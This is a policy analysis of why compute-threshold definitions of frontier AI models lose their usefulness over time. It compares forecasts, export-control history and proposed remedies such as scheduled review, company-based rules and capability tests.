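Predictions about training compute can be tested in the same way. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations in March 2023, and the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the first model should have passed Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations after 0.97 years, in March 2024. The first model known to have passed it, Grok-3, came out in February 2025, so it took about twice as long as predicted.

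California and New York now use the same threshold, 10^26 training operations, to separate the leading developers from everyone else. It will become less useful for that purpose when developers outside the leading group start to cross it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an April 2026 model that anyone can download, took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a tenth of the threshold.

| Yearly growth in followers' training compute | Assumption | 10^26 holds until |
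| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold | Budgets stay flat while chips get cheaper | January 2032 |
| 2.5-fold | Budgets also grow by two-thirds a year | November 2028 |
| 5-fold | Followers keep pace with the largest runs | September 2027 |

The plausible dates span more than four years, and the starting figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro could be wrong by a factor of ten, which is as large as the gap itself.

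Efficiency gains also weaken the threshold, because they let developers build equally capable models that fall below it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls between 3- and 60-fold a year. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations in July 2025, five times the threshold. At those rates, developers would have needed between about five and 18 months to match it with less computation than the threshold.

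GPT-5 matched Grok 4 in a month by Epoch's estimates, and DeepSeek-V3.2, with far less computation, matched it in five. Grok 4 was inefficient and therefore easy to match, so matching a typical leading model probably takes longer. Still, models below the threshold reached that level of ability more than a year before ordinary developers are expected to cross it, even on the fastest estimate. A regulator who only counts the models that have crossed the threshold would miss this.

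Forecasts about how developers will make progress can also be wrong. Caputo (2025) saw increasing evidence that gains from ever larger pretraining runs were coming to an end, with serious consequences for rules that rely on those gains. OpenAI still made gains in pretraining in 2026, which would have surprised a rule-maker who had stopped expecting gains from pretraining in early 2025. Better methods may explain much of OpenAI's progress, so Caputo could still be right about scale.

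### Forecasts of how many models will qualify

Two groups have forecast how many models will exceed each compute threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025) took the distribution of training compute among models released between 2017 and 2023 and projected it to 2028 under several scenarios. Their 90 percent range for the end of 2028 was 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 above 10^26. They expected more models to pass each threshold every year than the year before.

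It is too early to judge those totals. Epoch AI knew of 33 models above 10^25 in mid-2025, an average of about 15 a year since GPT-4. By mid-2026 it knew of at least 36. Reaching even 103 by the end of 2028 would take about 27 more a year. The count has barely grown since mid-2025, mostly because figures for closed models are missing, so the slowdown is weak evidence that the forecast was too high.

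In its own forecast of May 2025, Epoch AI assumed that the compute used in the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold a year. It calculated this rate by multiplying the growth rates of hardware spending, chip performance per dollar and training length. It then estimated the compute of smaller models relative to the largest from the distribution seen since 2010. It lowered its spending assumptions after finding that the first version implied an unreasonable demand for electricity in 2030.

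| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative: spending levels off | about 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads | about 80 | 528 |

These totals cover only "notable" models and count a base model once, however many versions its developer makes from it. They leave out many models far below the frontier. Of at least 324 models above 10^23 operations in May 2025, Epoch classed 156 as notable.

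A month before 2027, the public record shows two models trained with more than 10^26 operations and no growth in the largest training runs. If these had grown 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26, the largest would now be about 7 × 10^27. The largest that Epoch can estimate is still Grok 4, at a fifteenth of that. Companies may have put their computing into experiments and reinforcement learning, or they may have stopped publishing the figures, and outsiders cannot tell which. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and a complete list would at least show how many models exceed 10^25.

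### Warning signs

A regulator can notice that a category is decaying without knowing a growth rate. In several cases, the signs were visible months or years before anyone changed the rule.

| Sign | Case | When it appeared | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products built to fit just under the line | Nvidia's A800 chip | November 2022 | BIS dropped link speed from the test in October 2023 |
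| Ordinary parts that add up to a controlled product | Computer clusters of 70,000 MTOPS | May 1999 | GAO called the control ineffective in December 2000 |
| Foreign supply | Encryption | 1996, in the National Research Council's warning | The US dropped key-length limits for private buyers in January 2000 |
| Missing standards | EU high-risk rules | April 2025 | The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 |
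| Exceptions before the rule applies | EU high-risk rules | 2024, the exemption for minor tasks | Legislators narrowed "safety component" in 2026 |

Missing standards were the clearest sign that the category would change. Once CEN and CENELEC had missed their first deadline, companies could see that they would have little time to prepare, and legislators could see what the companies would ask for. Early exceptions are a weaker sign. The exemption for minor tasks sensibly narrowed an over-broad list and did not make the later changes inevitable, but it showed that lawmakers were still moving the boundary before anyone had tried to comply.

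The H20 chip shows why the sign of decay has to be read from performance in use. The chip was well below the licence threshold, but Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* put it 20 percent ahead of the banned H100 at inference. When a permitted product beats a banned one at work the government cares about, officials have measured the wrong thing, and raising or lowering the threshold won't help.

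Claims that a technology is available from foreign suppliers need checking against actual sales. Such claims were sound for encryption but weak for supercomputers. GAO noted that the government's 1998 study had found American firms and their partners dominating the market for mid-range and high-end machines.

Argument over which computation to count is a sign of decay specific to compute thresholds. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some proposed counting rules would let developers leave out large parts of their work, for example by ignoring repeated computation and abandoned branches of a training run. If companies start to press for such exclusions, or several models come in slightly below 10^25, regulators should suspect that developers are keeping their counts below the threshold on purpose. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls just under the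 threshold, but it is too rough to show intent.

### Scheduled review, and the powers already in law

The simplest remedy is to review the limit regularly, which the US tried with its export controls on supercomputers. In July 1999 Clinton told his advisers to recommend updates every six months, according to the White House. The Arms Control Association reported that his chief of staff, John Podesta, expected the limit for the middle group of countries to rise from 20,000 MTOPS to between 32,000 and 36,000 at the next review. It rose to 33,000 in February 2000, so the officials who would make the decision had forecast it well.

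The schedule kept the rule close to the market but did not address GAO's objection that presidents had skipped the military analysis. Exporters weren't satisfied either. Computerworld's *ITI pushes further export control relaxation* quotes an industry lobbyist saying that changes every six months barely kept pace. Clinton wanted to cut the 1997 law's six-month wait to one month, because a notification level set in one review took effect only around the time of the next.

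Current AI laws already contain several powers of revision:

| Power | What it allows | Use by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 7 | The Commission can add, change or remove listed high-risk uses | None apparent |
| AI Act, Article 51(3) | The Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks | None apparent |
| AI Act, Article 112 | The Commission must consider every year whether the high-risk and banned lists need changing | Views sought in a 2025 consultation; Parliament and Council added the 2026 bans through a new law |
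| California's SB 53 | The Department of Technology recommends updated definitions every year | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |

Articles 7 and 51(3) allow the Commission to make changes by delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either institution opposes it. Raising the threshold this way would be faster than the Omnibus, which took eight months. The Commission has probably not done so because a higher threshold would also exclude GPT-5.

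American agencies have less freedom to update definitions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that agencies can update them faster than legislatures can, but that courts have become readier to strike such updates down. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have addressed this by explicitly authorizing a state agency to set the compute threshold from January 2027, with 10^26 operations remaining the threshold if the agency did nothing. SB 53 does not include that power.

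A legal definition becomes even harder to revise once other states copy it. Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, that New York and Illinois have adopted California's definition and that a draft federal bill does too. For now, companies benefit from having one number. But three legislatures would have to pass amendments to change it everywhere, and if only one did, a model could be "frontier" in New York but not in California.

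### Thresholds that follow the leaders

A law could make its threshold move automatically by setting it at, say, a tenth of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 14 to 16 models a year would qualify under such a rule from 2025 to 2028, a nearly constant load for a regulator. In a rough check of Epoch AI's lists, five or six models from 2025 have high enough estimates of training compute, and five more without estimates might qualify. The lists are sparse for late 2025, so the forecast may have been only slightly high.

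If the line were a tenth of the largest known run, Grok 4's, it would now be 5 × 10^25 operations. GPT-5 would be above it and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which matches it on benchmarks, far below, so this remedy doesn't solve the efficiency problem. It also depends on a figure that leading companies don't publish. If a company has privately finished a run of 5 × 10^27 operations, the true line is 5 × 10^26, and developers whose runs fall between the two lines can't know that their duties have lapsed.

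A moving threshold keeps the category small, which suits a regulator with few staff. The larger objection is that it drops models from the category because bigger ones exist, whether or not the older ones have become safer.

Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes the debate over chip controls as also moving towards a sliding scale, in which the chip performance allowed to China would rise with the American frontier. A sliding scale makes more sense for chip controls than for models, because the controls are meant to preserve a lead, which is relative.

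### Rules for companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the firms that build the strongest models instead of sorting the models into categories. Their sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this to American banking and insurance, where products change quickly and the law regulates the institution.

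They argue, in part, that training compute is getting harder to define. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, a regulator has to decide whether all of that computation counts as training. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a new model below the threshold, lawmakers have to decide whether the new model is covered too. They think these questions can be answered, but expect states to answer them differently and companies to exploit the differences.

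They also argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A foreign government could steal a training method from a badly guarded company, or an employee could sabotage its safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might do what one large model can, though none of them would cross a compute threshold. A rule that applies to the company can cover all of these dangers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company threshold to need changing much less often than a model threshold, because the firms at the frontier change more slowly than their products. The holding-time estimate supports this expectation for the number of firms but not for the dollar amount. Based on its total spending on computing, Anthropic would have been exempt in 2023 but would now exceed the threshold many times over. If a company spends $100 million a year and its spending grows 3.5-fold annually,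 as training costs have, it reaches $1 billion a year in 22 months.

Spending is still a better test than the $500 million in revenue that California uses, since it would include a rich laboratory that sells nothing. A spending test would miss an efficient developer with a modest budget, a serious gap if strong models keep getting cheaper. The sample text also includes a test of whether a company aims at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which lawyers could dispute at length.

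According to Lawfare, federal officials are considering a self-regulatory organisation, a body run by the industry under a federal supervisor, whose rules would bind every frontier developer. It could rewrite its definitions without a vote in Congress. The usual worry is that the companies it regulates would end up controlling it.

### Capability tests

Testing what a model can do avoids the errors of counting compute, as the NSA's classified benchmark is meant to, but it doesn't slow the category's decay. Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that rate, the best models would pass a threshold set 10 points above today's best in about nine months, and open-weight models would pass it roughly four months later. At the earlier pace of 6 points a year, the best models would have taken 20 months to pass it.

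One version of California's 2024 bill combined a compute threshold with a performance test. It covered any model expected to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Equally capable models would have stayed in the category even as training became more efficient, but more and more ordinary models would have entered it each year. After companies objected, legislators replaced this test with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which has the opposite effect, because models drop out of the category as they become cheaper to train.

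Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a different objection, that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one triggers duties. The public depends heavily on those developers to find out what their models can do. The NSA's test partly avoids this problem because government agencies do the testing, but developers still choose whether to submit a model. It is unclear how free that choice is. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asserts that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases using criteria it has not specified.

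Maldonado wants Congress to have a federal testing centre write a definition based on abilities, consult industry on it and update it regularly. This would combine a capability test with scheduled review and remove the secrecy of the NSA's arrangement. Officials would still have to choose between a fixed level of ability and one that rises as the leading models improve.

### Expiry dates

Legislators can also set a rule to expire unless they renew it, as they did in American export law. The Export Administration Act, the statute behind the supercomputer controls, expired in August 1994. President Clinton had issued an executive order the day before to keep its rules in force, and GAO described that extension as indefinite. The expiry date did not force a review of the controls, because the president could use another power to extend them.

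An expiry date might have been more useful in a narrower provision, such as the 1997 rule that tied computer export controls to MTOPS, a measure of computing speed. That rule had no end date, and an attempt to repeal it in 2003 failed. If it had expired after five years, its supporters would have had to win a vote to keep it.

For AI, it would make sense to let the numerical threshold expire and keep the duty. The law would also have to state what happens if nobody sets a new threshold. If the duty lapses along with the old one, companies can escape it by delaying. If the old threshold continues, as under California's 2024 bill, the deadline puts little pressure on anyone to replace it. A default that made the rule stricter, such as a lower threshold, would give companies a reason to help agree on a new one.

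### The case for letting a category fade

All these remedies assume that a category should be kept from decaying. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons to doubt this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve fast. By "normal" they do not mean harmless or unimportant.

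Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that try to keep powerful models in a few hands, because such policies get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper and concentrate control in a few companies whose failure would affect everyone. They prefer to strengthen defenses where harm happens, for example by patching software faster, and argue that a model's developer often cannot know whether a request is part of an attack. On this view, the erosion of a compute threshold matters little, and officials would do more good by working on those defenses than by trying to preserve the threshold.

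The older categories give this some support. NIH relaxed its rules on gene splicing as evidence of safety built up, and nobody has shown that this harmed the public. The encryption limits had weakened American products while foreign ones spread.

But those technologies did not change in the respect that mattered. The K-12 strain of *E. coli* was no more dangerous in 1981 than in 1976; scientists just knew it better. A computer rated at 2,000 MTOPS in 1993 could do the same work in 1999. Leading chatbots were an ordinary product in 2023 and still are, but they have since gained abilities that nobody had tested when the public got used to them, so experience with the earlier models is only partial evidence about the later ones.

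Exempting a dangerous model is also harder to correct than regulating a harmless one, because a government can grant an exemption later but cannot recall published weights. Barnett considers the release of dangerous models and continued progress in training methods almost impossible to reverse, and recommends caution because nobody would know in advance when the point of no return would come.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a model's ability to hack is not the same as its effect, because it does little damage where defenders use the same model first. Even on their view, six months' warning for defenders is useful. The disagreement is narrower for rules about uses. A hiring tool can reject people unfairly whether AI is a normal technology or an extraordinary one, and it rejects more people as more employers adopt it. The argument for relaxing a rule because a technology has become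 common works best for a fixed ability that many people already have. Officials can exempt that ability without exempting everything that later products do under the same name.

### Elections and scandals

No growth rate would have dated the end of Biden's reporting rule. The forecast that mattered in 2024 was for the November vote.

Scandals have reversed this trend and tightened rules. Two Chinese rocket failures led Congress to treat American satellites as weapons, though the satellites had not changed. The discovery of American computers in a Russian nuclear laboratory brought about the 1997 law even though the market was pushing towards looser controls. In November 2026, soon after the Megaspeed affair embarrassed the Commerce Department, BIS extended its chip rules to rented computing. Companies had been renting chips for years, so a careful observer could have predicted the rule but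 not the month it would come.

A forecaster can at least identify vulnerable categories, such as those that rest on a president's signature or an unfinished regulation. These can disappear soon after an inauguration, as Biden's reporting rule did. But the licence threshold of 4,800 TPP for chips, which also dates from Biden's presidency and rests on a regulation that BIS could rewrite, is still in force.
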